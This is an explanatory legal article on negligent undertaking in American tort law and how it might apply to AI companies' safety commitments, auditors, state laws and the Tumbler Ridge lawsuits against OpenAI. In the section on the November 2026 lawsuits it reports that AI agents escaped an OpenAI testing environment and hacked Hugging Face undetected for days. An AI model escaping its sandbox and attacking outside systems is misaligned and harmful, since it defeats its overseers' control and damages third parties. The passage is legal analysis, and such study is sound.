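# The negligent undertaking doctrine and AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

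## The rule: who volunteers protection must take reasonable care

Negligent undertaking is a claim in American tort law, the law under which injured people sue for compensation. It applies when a person or firm volunteers to protect someone, does so carelessly and thereby causes physical harm. Even someone who had no duty to help must take reasonable care once they start. Courts developed the rule in cases about shopkeepers, lighthouses, school crossings and landlords' security guards. It now matters to AI companies because they voluntarily publish commitments to test and monitor their systems, bring in outside auditors, and offer answers to users who are ill or in crisis. Lawyers have begun to plead the claim against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

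### The bystander and the department store

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and caused damage as a result. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause a certain harm to a certain class of people. If the defendant owed no such duty, the claim fails, however badly the defendant behaved. The standard of care is what a reasonable person or firm would have done. It is used to decide whether the defendant broke a duty, not whether one existed.

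Strangers owe each other no duty to rescue. In the usual illustration, given by Abraham and Kendrick (2023), a driver who negligently hits a pedestrian is liable, but a bystander who fails to rescue the pedestrian is not. Lawyers call the driver's conduct misfeasance and the bystander's nonfeasance. The law makes exceptions for certain relationships, such as those between a railroad and its passengers or an innkeeper and guests, and also for people who begin to help.

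The New York Supreme Court's *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros* (1935), a trial judge's ruling despite the court's name, shows why. Mary Zelenko fell ill in a department store. According to her estate, the store kept her in its infirmary for six hours without medical care, and she died. The judge assumed that the store owed her nothing, but reasoned that if it had left her where she was, a bystander would have called an ambulance. By taking her out of sight, the store cut her off from that help. He refused to dismiss the suit, and the New York Appellate Division's *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros* (1936) upheld his decision without giving reasons. Neither court decided whether the estate's account was true, but the suit could proceed because the account, if true, meant the store had left her worse off than if it had done nothing.

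### The elements

American courts mostly take the wording of the rule from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement binds a court only to the extent that the court adopts it. The Second Restatement (1965) has two sections on the subject, and the Illinois Supreme Court quotes both in *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011).

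Section 323 concerns liability to the person served. Someone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide a service that he should recognize as necessary to protect another's person or property must perform it with reasonable care. If he does not, he is liable for the resulting physical harm when either his carelessness increased the risk of that harm or the harm occurred because the other person relied on the undertaking.

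Section 324A extends the duty to third persons, people whom the service protects though someone else asked for it. Any one of three conditions will do, and the Third Circuit's *Byers v. Finishing Systems, Inc* (2026) has an example of each:

- The carelessness increased the risk. A repairman fixes a grocery store's light so badly that it falls on a customer.
- The defendant took over a duty that the client already owed to the third person. A manager takes responsibility for a building, and with it the owner's duty to keep visitors safe.
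- The client or the third person relied on the service. Tenants count on the security guard that their landlord has chosen to provide.

The Third Restatement, which the Institute completed in 2012, restates these rules as §42 (the person served) and §43 (third persons) and widens them in some respects. Schwartz and Appel, two defense lawyers, point out in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties under the Third Restatement* (2011), a critique based on a 2005 draft, that the rules no longer require that the defendant should recognize the service as *necessary* for protection. It is enough that he knows or should know that it reduces the risk. The service may also benefit a class of people rather than only a particular person. The new text is stricter in another respect, because it requires the risk to exceed the risk that existed without the undertaking. The 1965 text left that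 comparison open, and courts have disagreed about it.

Unlike the other two conditions, taking over another's duty can create liability without increased risk or reliance. Schwartz and Appel describe the Third Restatement's example of a community organization that offers to clear the sidewalk in front of a store but fails to do so after an ice storm, and a passer-by slips. The organization is liable because it took over the store owner's duty, even though the ice is no worse than it would have been and the passer-by may never have heard of the offer.

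### Promises, reliance and scope

A person undertakes a protective service by starting to perform it. In a 1965 caveat to §323, the Institute declined to decide whether promising to perform one is also enough. A comment on the section observed that courts had begun to blur the line between acting badly (misfeasance) and failing to act (nonfeasance) where someone relied on a promise and came to harm. Illinois appeals courts concluded that a plaintiff who complains of a broken promise rather than bad work must prove reliance.

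Under the Third Restatement, a promise counts as an undertaking. Schwartz and Appel object that this would treat a utility company that misses its own announced date for a safety feature the same as one that installs the feature badly. They are right that both companies would have made an undertaking, but the plaintiff must still show added risk or reliance. A late safety feature leaves the public at the same risk as before the announcement, unless someone gave something up because of the announcement.

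A person relies on a service when they drop another precaution because they count on it. The standard case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978). For the first two weeks of school, a Brooklyn mother walked her six-year-old son to class and saw a police crossing guard at a busy intersection every day. She then took a job and let him go without her. One morning in November 1967, the guard called in sick. The police neither sent a replacement, as their own regulations provided, nor told the school principal, and a taxi hit the boy and left him with severe brain damage. The jury put 75% of the responsibility on the city and 25% on the taxi's owner. The court upheld the verdict, reasoning that the boy had been in greater danger than if the police had never taken on the crossing, because then his mother would have arranged for someone to go with him.

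Without the mother's mistaken belief, the claim would fail. In the New York case *Rosado v Alhati*, a father had left his daughter at school knowing that the guard was not at his post, so the father could not have relied on the guard. New York also requires people who sue a city to have had direct contact with the city's agents. The New York Appellate Digest (2018) reports a ruling that a family failed this test although the guard had greeted the children and they had followed her instructions. This requirement comes from the special rules on suits against municipalities, so a private company cannot count on it.

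The duty covers only the particular service that the defendant undertook. In *Bell v. Hutsell*, two parents told their son that they would not tolerate drinking at his party and would monitor it. According to the complaint, guests under 21 drank in front of them anyway, and Daniel Bell, aged 18, drove off and died in a crash. The Illinois Supreme Court found no act aimed at stopping the drinking, such as confiscating alcohol or sending guests home. Monitoring alone did not count because it did nothing to protect anyone. The court added that even if the parents had begun to perform, they had not raised the risk, and no guest could have relied on words spoken only to the son. It contrasted an earlier Illinois case that allowed a claim to proceed where two brothers had taken complete charge of an unconscious 16-year-old girl and kept others from calling for help.

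Byers applies the same limit to a business. A pump manufacturer installed paint pumps at an Army depot and spent between half an hour and two hours showing workers how to run them. Two months later, static electricity ignited paint-thinner vapor, killing two workers and badly burning a third. The plaintiffs argued that the manufacturer knew the hazards better than anyone. The Third Circuit answered that the manufacturer's duty extended only as far as its undertaking, regardless of what it knew, and that it had undertaken to teach the use of the pumps, not workplace safety. A plaintiff's case therefore depends heavily on how the court describes the service. An undertaking to train workers in general would have covered this accident, but the court described the service as training them to operate a pump.

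Under a comment on §323, a volunteer may also normally stop helping at any time, unless the help has left the other person worse off. Where people have come to rely on a service, a warning may be enough to meet the duty of reasonable care. The court in *Florence* would have excused the city if it had shown that it was short of officers and had told the principal. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 1955 lighthouse case. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it had led ships to depend on the light, it had to keep the light working or warn that it was out.

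Both 1965 Restatement sections cover only physical harm to people or their property, not financial loss alone. Emotional distress is harder to classify because some services exist to protect a person's state of mind. D.C. courts make an exception for serious emotional distress without physical danger if the defendant's undertaking necessarily involves the plaintiff's emotional well-being and such distress is especially likely. The court that set out this exception called it limited.

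### Increased risk: compared with what?

Careless protection is nearly always worse than careful protection. It is often still better than none. Whether it "increases the risk" therefore depends on the baseline. Some invented figures show how much:

| Situation (invented numbers) | People harmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 |
| Careful monitoring | 4 |
| Careless monitoring | 8 |
| Careless monitoring, and others drop their own precautions | 12 |

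Under the Third Restatement, the baseline is the 10 people who would be harmed without any monitoring. A careless monitor who reduces that number to 8 has not increased the risk, even though careful monitoring would have reduced it to 4. If families, schools or doctors become less vigilant because they believe someone is watching, and the number rises to 12, the monitor has increased the risk.

Many courts read the 1965 text the same way. The fullest explanation is in the Third Circuit's *Turbe v. Government of the Virgin Islands* (1991). A man with a machete attacked Roger Turbe near his home at night, under street lights that had been broken for some time despite residents' complaints. Turbe argued that the power authority had increased the risk by failing to repair them. The court replied that, on his reading, every careless performance would increase the risk by definition, and anyone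 who stopped a protective service without notice could be liable. It held that the proper comparison was with a street that had never had lights. It also found no reliance, because Turbe did not claim that the lights had changed his behavior, and nothing suggested that the authority should have expected them to change pedestrians' behavior. The Sixth Circuit adopted the same baseline in *Myers v. United States* (1994), and a South Dakota decision quoted the *Myers* test in 2025. In *Toomer v. United States* (2010), the Ninth Circuit applied California law and rejected a claim over a shooting because the government had not increased the danger by providing security at a club.

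A plaintiff who relied on the service does not have to show that it raised the overall risk above the baseline. Suppose that careless monitoring brings the total down to 8, but one of the eight had canceled a precaution of her own because she trusted the monitor. Although the service helped on average, it did not help her, and she can sue on the reliance condition.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Hamil v. Bashline* (1978) is more favorable to plaintiffs. Kenneth Hamil arrived at a hospital with severe chest pains. A faulty outlet disabled the electrocardiograph, and nobody could find a second machine. He received no further treatment there, so his wife drove him to a private doctor's office, where he died. Her expert testified that proper treatment would have given him a 75% chance of survival; the hospital's expert thought he would have died regardless. The court held that evidence of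 increased risk was enough to send the question of cause to the jury, and it measured the increase against the care the hospital should have given. In the invented figures, that baseline is 4, so the careless monitor who reaches 8 has increased the risk.

In *Hamil*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the jury must still find, on the balance of probabilities, that the added risk was a substantial factor in the harm. *Defensive AI*, Gringras's draft article on chatbots that answer medical questions, instead cites the case for the proposition that a plaintiff need only show that bad service raised the risk. If, as in the table, careful monitoring would have spared four of the eight people harmed, a plaintiff with only these statistics has an even chance of being one of the four, which is not enough under a rule that the court quoted with approval. Hamil's widow could point to a 75% chance.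 It may also matter that her husband was a patient whom the hospital had begun to examine, unlike a pedestrian under a broken street light.

The outcome can depend on the state. Pennsylvania follows the Second Restatement. Kansas has adopted §324A, as the Kansas Court of Appeals noted in *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*. Illinois uses the 1965 sections but interprets the theory narrowly. The high courts of Iowa and Nebraska had discussed parts of the Third Restatement by 2010, while Delaware's high court declined in 2009 to adopt any of it.

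### Contract, misrepresentation and risks of one's own making

Negligent undertaking resembles several other claims, most closely breach of contract. *Duty Under Negligent Breach of Contract Claims* (Bittakis, 2015) uses the example of a store that hires an electrician to fix a loose light, which then injures a customer. The store can sue for breach of contract without proving carelessness, because contractual obligations are strict and it only has to show that the electrician did not do what he agreed to do. It can also recover purely financial losses. The customer has no contract with the electrician, so she must sue in tort and prove both physical harm and a lack of reasonable care. Unlike an undertaking, which can be entirely free, a contract also ordinarily requires consideration (something given in return for the promise), although contract law will enforce some free promises on which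 people have relied.

Misrepresentation requires a false statement that someone believed and acted on. If a company sincerely announces a monitoring program and then runs it badly, its fault lies in how it ran the program, and it may have said nothing false when it announced it. But a company that lies about a program it never started may be liable for misrepresentation even in a court that does not treat a bare promise as an undertaking.

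Anyone who creates a risk owes reasonable care, even without having volunteered protection. A driver owes it to pedestrians, for example. In *Turbe*, the Third Circuit observed that the power authority might have been liable if a defective light pole had fallen on someone, because the authority would have created the danger. A plaintiff who can trace the injury to a hazard the defendant created does not need to prove a promise, reliance or a baseline. Negligent undertaking applies when the danger came from somewhere else, such as an attacker, an illness or a passing taxi, and the defendant had offered to protect against it.

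## Whether safety commitments and outside audits count as undertakings

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories promised to test their models by having insiders and outsiders attack them (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, to report on their models' abilities and limits, to research risks to society, and to support work on large social problems. Companies made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Some also publish safety frameworks stating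 which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches set thresholds.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments by checking what each had published by the end of 2024 against 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

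A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well but keep its methods secret. A plaintiff could use the scores to decide which documents to demand, but not to prove carelessness.

The wording of the commitments causes a plaintiff more trouble. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would break that promise. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then available in the industry, so a company that released the second-best model had promised nothing about it. The September text instead compared each new model with the company's own best. Such limits on the scope of the undertaking could decide a case.

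### An invented case

Suppose a lab promises in its safety framework to test each model before release to see whether it can help an attacker take over industrial control systems. The lab also promises to hold back any model that can do so until it has added safeguards. It publishes test results for three models, then skips the test on the fourth because a competitor is about to launch. A criminal uses the fourth model to break into the controls of a chemical plant, and the escaping gas injures a woman who lives nearby and has never heard of the lab.

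If she sues for negligent undertaking, the lab can dispute most elements of the claim. It will first argue that it provided no service, because its framework describes how it runs its own business, and a business may change its policies. Section 324A covers services to someone else, and nobody asked this lab for a framework. The White House commitments fit that wording better because the government asked for them. The White House said the companies "have chosen to undertake immediately" these commitments, although a court need not read that phrase in its legal sense.

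The content of the promise matters more. Like the parents' monitoring in *Bell*, testing can reveal a danger without removing it, so the neighbor should base her claim on the promise to hold back a dangerous model. A lab that promised only to test and publish the results would be much harder to sue.

In a court that does not treat a bare promise as an undertaking, the parties would also dispute whether the lab ever began performing. The neighbor would say the service was testing the lab's models, which the lab had done three times and then stopped, much like the crossing guard in *Florence*. The lab would say that each model's test was a separate service and that it never started the fourth.

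The neighbor must also belong to the group the service was meant to protect. A test for attacks on industrial plants plainly benefits those who live beside them. A general promise to keep the public safe is a weaker basis for a claim. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) observe that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. A court might have the same worry about a promise made to everyone.

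Carelessness is the easiest part of the plaintiff's case, because the lab was able to run the test but skipped it for commercial reasons. Carelessness would be harder to prove if the lab had run a weak test. If the lab had openly withdrawn its promise before the release, as some companies have done with parts of their commitments, it could argue that a volunteer is normally free to stop.

In most courts, the plaintiff's claim would probably fail on both increased risk and reliance. Under the *Turbe* baseline, she loses because a lab that had never promised anything would have released the same untested model and put her in the same danger. She would do better in a court that followed *Hamil* and compared the lab's conduct with a careful test.

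She did not rely on the framework herself, but under §324A she can base her claim on the reliance of the person who received the service. The plant's operator might have postponed a security upgrade because it trusted the lab's promise. She would need evidence that it did, and a court would still have to accept that the lab was providing a service to the operator. This is easier to show when the recipient is a business customer. If a hospital buys the model and skips its own tests because the lab said it had tested for a particular fault, a patient injured by that fault can cite the skipped tests as evidence of reliance.

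The neighbor might argue instead that the government did not regulate the companies because it relied on their promises. Wang and colleagues warn that public commitments can make companies appear to be acting when they have changed nothing. But the Trump administration had another reason for not pursuing large-scale regulation, which was fear that it would harm the country's ability to compete with China, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The neighbor would also have to show that a law would have required this particular test in time.

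Finally, she must prove that the skipped test caused her injury. She must show that the test would probably have revealed the danger, that the lab would probably have acted on the result, and that the criminal would probably have failed without this model. If a rival was already selling an equally capable model, he could have used that instead. The lab will also argue that the criminal is to blame. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend not to hold a defendant liable for misuse by someone else that the defendant could not have foreseen. This lab would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because its own framework described it. However, some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because the courts thought such liability would be bad for society.

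### What ordinary negligence already covers

The neighbor has a simpler claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues apply to AI developers the ordinary duty of anyone who creates a risk. In one of their examples, a company releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal uses the system to develop a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of property damage. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing law, whether or not it promised to run a test.

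In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence as the main basis for suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He prefers it to products liability and to strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took all due care. He does so partly because negligence takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. If courts agree with him, the neighbor can argue that the lab created a danger by releasing the model, without addressing the promise, the baseline or reliance.

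Negligent undertaking would help a plaintiff mainly if a court held that AI developers have no general duty to protect people from criminals who use their models. She could then argue that the lab had taken on such a duty by promising to guard against the type of crime that harmed her. She would still have to prove increased risk or reliance, and a court that had rejected the general duty on policy grounds might also reject a duty based on the lab's promise.

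The negligent undertaking theory is more useful against a company that did not create the danger, such as one that volunteers to screen other developers' models. Ramakrishnan proposes to address economic and emotional injury, which the theory mostly does not cover, by expanding the ordinary duty of care to cases where a model behaves much like a human who commits a serious wrong.

A commitment can also be evidence of the standard of care, which is separate from creating a duty. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

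Kierans and colleagues discuss the case under the heading "Duty of Care", but it concerns how careful the tug's owner had to be, not whether the owner owed any care. The difference matters to the neighbor. If the lab already owes her a duty, she can show the jury its framework as evidence that the lab itself thought the test worthwhile, without having to prove that anyone relied on the framework. But that evidence cannot create a duty if the lab doesn't already owe her one.

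The evidence is stronger when many companies make the same promise. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and a commitment signed by 16 companies looks more like an industry standard than one lab's framework does. A lab could still argue that it promised more than reasonable care required, and that a company may miss an ambitious target without being careless. But under the tugboat case, even if most companies protected their model weights poorly, a court could find that each of them should have done better.

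### Outside auditors and evaluators

Some labs hire outside evaluators to test their models before release. An evaluator did not build the model, so an injured person may be unable to argue that the evaluator created the danger. Section 324A fits the evaluator better than it fits the lab, because the evaluator provides a client with a service that protects other people.

Suppose that in the invented case the lab had hired an evaluator, which ran the test carelessly and reported that the model was safe. The neighbor could try each of the three conditions in §324A:

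- **Increased risk.** Her chances depend on what the lab would have done without the evaluator. If it would have released the model anyway, the bad audit left her no worse off. But if the lab would not have released the model without a favorable report, then without the audit there would have been no release and no attack.
- **Taking over the lab's duty.** She could argue that the evaluator took over the lab's duty to test with reasonable care. The evaluator would reply that the lab ran its own tests too and kept the final decision, so the audit added to the lab's work and did not replace it.
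- **Reliance.** The lab may have canceled its own test because it trusted the evaluator. Reliance by the client is enough, so it does not matter that the neighbor had never heard of either company.

The evaluator's best defense is usually the scope of its work, as it was for the pump manufacturer in *Byers*. An evaluator that agreed to spend two weeks testing whether a model could write malicious software did not undertake to look for biological hazards, even if its staff knew a great deal about them. A report that called the model "safe" without stating what the evaluator had tested would weaken that defense. Similarly, an outsider who reports one flaw for a reward has not undertaken to find the others.

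Organizations that write testing standards are further from the harm, because they may never see the model and cannot usually make a lab follow their advice. A plaintiff would have to show that the lab relied on a careless standard, for example by dropping a stricter test of its own. If the standard only added a weak test to what the lab already did, the plaintiff would struggle to show that it left anyone worse off.

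### When a statute requires the promise

California and New York now legally require part of this voluntary practice. Both states' rules on safety frameworks apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if such a developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). Whistleblowers can sue to enforce their own protections, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that they can obtain only injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) and attorneys' fees.

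New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act as originally signed set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the penalty section (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*), the act creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue under the act itself.

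These provisions do not abolish ordinary negligence claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the violation of a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute exists to prevent the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. In the invented case, the neighbor could argue that the lab broke the law as well as its promise by skipping the test. The lab would answer that the legislature chose to leave enforcement to the attorney general. The neighbor could reply that both legislatures found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", a finding that appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act. This finding does not create a duty, but it suggests that neither legislature meant its publication rules to replace reasonable care.

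The statutes also complicate the undertaking theory, because a lab can argue that it did not volunteer anything if the law required it to publish a framework. But each law penalizes a lab for breaking its own framework, so the lab still has some choice over what to promise. A plaintiff could argue that the lab volunteered any test the statute did not require.

The older promises may also have an end date. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies intended to follow the White House commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A company could now argue that state law has replaced some of these commitments, although it is unclear whether the companies had state statutes in mind.

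### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 use AI companies' statements about safety in different ways. Both suits followed an incident in July, when AI agents escaped from an OpenAI testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither complaint lists negligence among the legal grounds in its heading.

On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on California's statute against unfair business practices. The nonprofits asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They accused the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or the public's enjoyment of its rights. The Associated Press's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants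 to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits also claimed to have diverted resources from other work to address the danger.

The nonprofits open their complaint with the companies' warnings about danger rather than their promises of protection. They cite, for example, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". In a negligence case, such a warning could help prove that a company foresaw a risk, but it would not show that the company had undertaken to protect anyone from it.

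California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied more on the promises when he sued OpenAI four days later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the same statute and the state's public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

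Bonta treats the assurances as misleading statements, not as undertakings. He is seeking court orders, penalties and OpenAI's profits from the practices he challenges, not compensation for an injured person. If Hugging Face sued, it would have little need for the undertaking theory, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. Bonta also argues that governments and businesses should not have to pay for new protection against AI companies' experiments, but a plaintiff who claimed reliance would need to show that someone had given up protection they already had.

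## Monitoring users and answering them: the first lawsuits

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. She then opened a second account and continued using ChatGPT.

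By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in California federal court over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). Families filed the first seven in April, and 30 more followed on September 2. British Columbia's premier then blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The province and the local school board sued later that month.

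The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The September suits also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked the referral, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. That threshold required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a defendant in the suits, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

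Negligent undertaking is the fifth of the province's eight claims. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), the province alleges that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting threats and referring them to the police, then did it carelessly. Sharma found the same eight headings, in the same order, in one of the April family suits. The other claims include failure to warn the police, defective design, and negligent entrustment, or giving something dangerous to a person unfit to have it.

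### What OpenAI took on, and for whom

The plaintiffs describe the service broadly, as finding and reporting dangerous users. OpenAI could describe it more narrowly, as enforcing its own rules and reporting only cases that meet its threshold. Under the narrower description, the plaintiffs would have to prove that a careful reviewer would have seen an immediate risk in June 2025, eight months before the shooting.

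They could also argue that once OpenAI decided to ban a dangerous user, it had to take reasonable care to keep her out. This argument avoids the problem in *Bell*, where the parents only watched the party. Closing an account is an act aimed at stopping the danger, much like sending a guest home.

OpenAI can reply that §324A requires a service to someone else, and that it monitors ChatGPT only for its own purposes. This reply is more convincing for the ban than for referrals to the police. Passing on threats looks like a service to the police, and the referral program plainly exists to protect the people a user might attack.

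Some of the plaintiffs face a further difficulty because the Restatement sections cover only physical harm. The families of the dead and the people who were shot meet that condition. The province is claiming financial losses: the cost of policing, health care, replacement staff and a new school. Teachers and students who escaped physical injury but suffer from trauma would need a court to make an exception like the one in D.C.

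### Did anyone rely on the monitoring?

Sharma identifies reliance by the authorities or the public as the untested part of the claim. In *Florence*, the mother stopped walking her son to school because she had seen the guard at the crossing. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would need similar evidence. For example, a school official worried about the shooter might have decided not to call the police because he believed OpenAI would report any real threat. General confidence that AI companies watch for violence would probably not be enough, because it would not show that anyone gave up a precaution.

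Nobody in Tumbler Ridge could have relied in February on a statement OpenAI made in April. Responding to that month's lawsuits, the company said it had a "zero tolerance" policy on the use of its tools to assist violence and had strengthened its safeguards, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Victims of a later attack might cite that statement.

### Was an ineffective ban worse than no monitoring?

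Under the *Turbe* baseline, the plaintiffs must compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had never monitored anyone. Without monitoring, the shooter would have kept her first account, and nobody would have called the police. At worst, the ban made her open a second account. Even if that account hid her history from OpenAI's reviewers, a company with no reviewers would not have noticed that history either.

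In *Zelenko*, a department store took a sick woman out of the sight of people who might have helped her. The plaintiffs could compare OpenAI to the store, but the comparison would work only if OpenAI's involvement had stopped someone else from raising the alarm. The shooter's conversations were private from the start, so OpenAI did not hide them from anyone.

The baseline in *Hamil* would help the plaintiffs more, because it would compare OpenAI's decision with careful monitoring. The plaintiffs say careful monitoring would have led to a call to the police, so the decision could have increased the risk. They would still have to show that the police would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later. *Toomer*, in which the Ninth Circuit applied California law, suggests that a federal court in California may prefer the stricter baseline.

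### The duty borrowed from psychotherapy

The suits' main negligence claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They told the campus police, who questioned him and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He then killed her. The court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

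According to Lior, 29 states now impose such a duty on therapists, and another 17 permit but do not require therapists to disclose a threat. The duty comes from the therapist's relationship with the patient and knowledge of the danger, so a plaintiff does not have to show that the therapist promised anything, that anyone relied on the therapist, or that therapy made the patient more dangerous. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win on this claim, they will not need the undertaking theory.

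Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in an October filing that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That answers the argument that the existing rule covers OpenAI, but a court could still extend the rule.

Lior favors a narrow extension and considers this case relatively straightforward because software flagged the messages and people then reviewed them. She also sees serious difficulties, since even trained therapists predict violence poorly and a company that reviews violent talk among millions of users would raise many false alarms. Tarasoff's killer had named his victim, but a chatbot user may talk about violence without identifying a target.

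Under the undertaking theory, a court need not decide whether ChatGPT resembles a therapist, because even a stranger can take on a duty by volunteering protection. But the theory again raises the questions of reliance and increased risk, on which the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are weakest.

### OpenAI's defenses and the chat logs

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. In its September motions, it cited the witnesses and records there and the province's interest in questions about its police, schools, gun laws and mental health care, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules would leave some families with very little compensation. If the cases move to Canada,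 American courts may never decide the undertaking claim.

On November 18, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that they had no duty to warn the police. OpenAI makes the same argument in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it adds that it could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Lack of knowledge will be harder to argue in the Tumbler Ridge suits, because OpenAI's staff reviewed the shooter's account. The absence of a prior duty does not defeat the undertaking claim, which assumes that OpenAI had no duty until it volunteered. OpenAI could better answer that claim by pointing to the scope of its monitoring, the lack of reliance and the baseline.

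OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This defense matters most for claims about what ChatGPT told the shooter. The undertaking claim concerns a decision not to call the police and a ban that did not work, so a court could decide it without judging ChatGPT's words.

The argument has already met resistance in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), where a federal judge in Florida let claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed. Tech Justice Law, an organization on the plaintiff's side, reads the ruling as finding that chatbot output lacks the human intention that protected expression requires. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind courts in California.

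On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the shooter's chat logs released on December 8, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no compelling reason for secrecy, partly because the media had already published many of the messages. OpenAI had also failed to show that the federal law against disclosing users' electronic communications applied to ChatGPT. Corley had apparently not yet ruled on the motion to dismiss.

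The logs could help the plaintiffs prove carelessness, for instance if the second account contained clear warnings. They could also support claims that ChatGPT itself made the shooting more likely. But they are unlikely to prove reliance, because evidence that someone dropped a precaution would have to come from the police, the school or the families.

### A claim against Sam Altman personally

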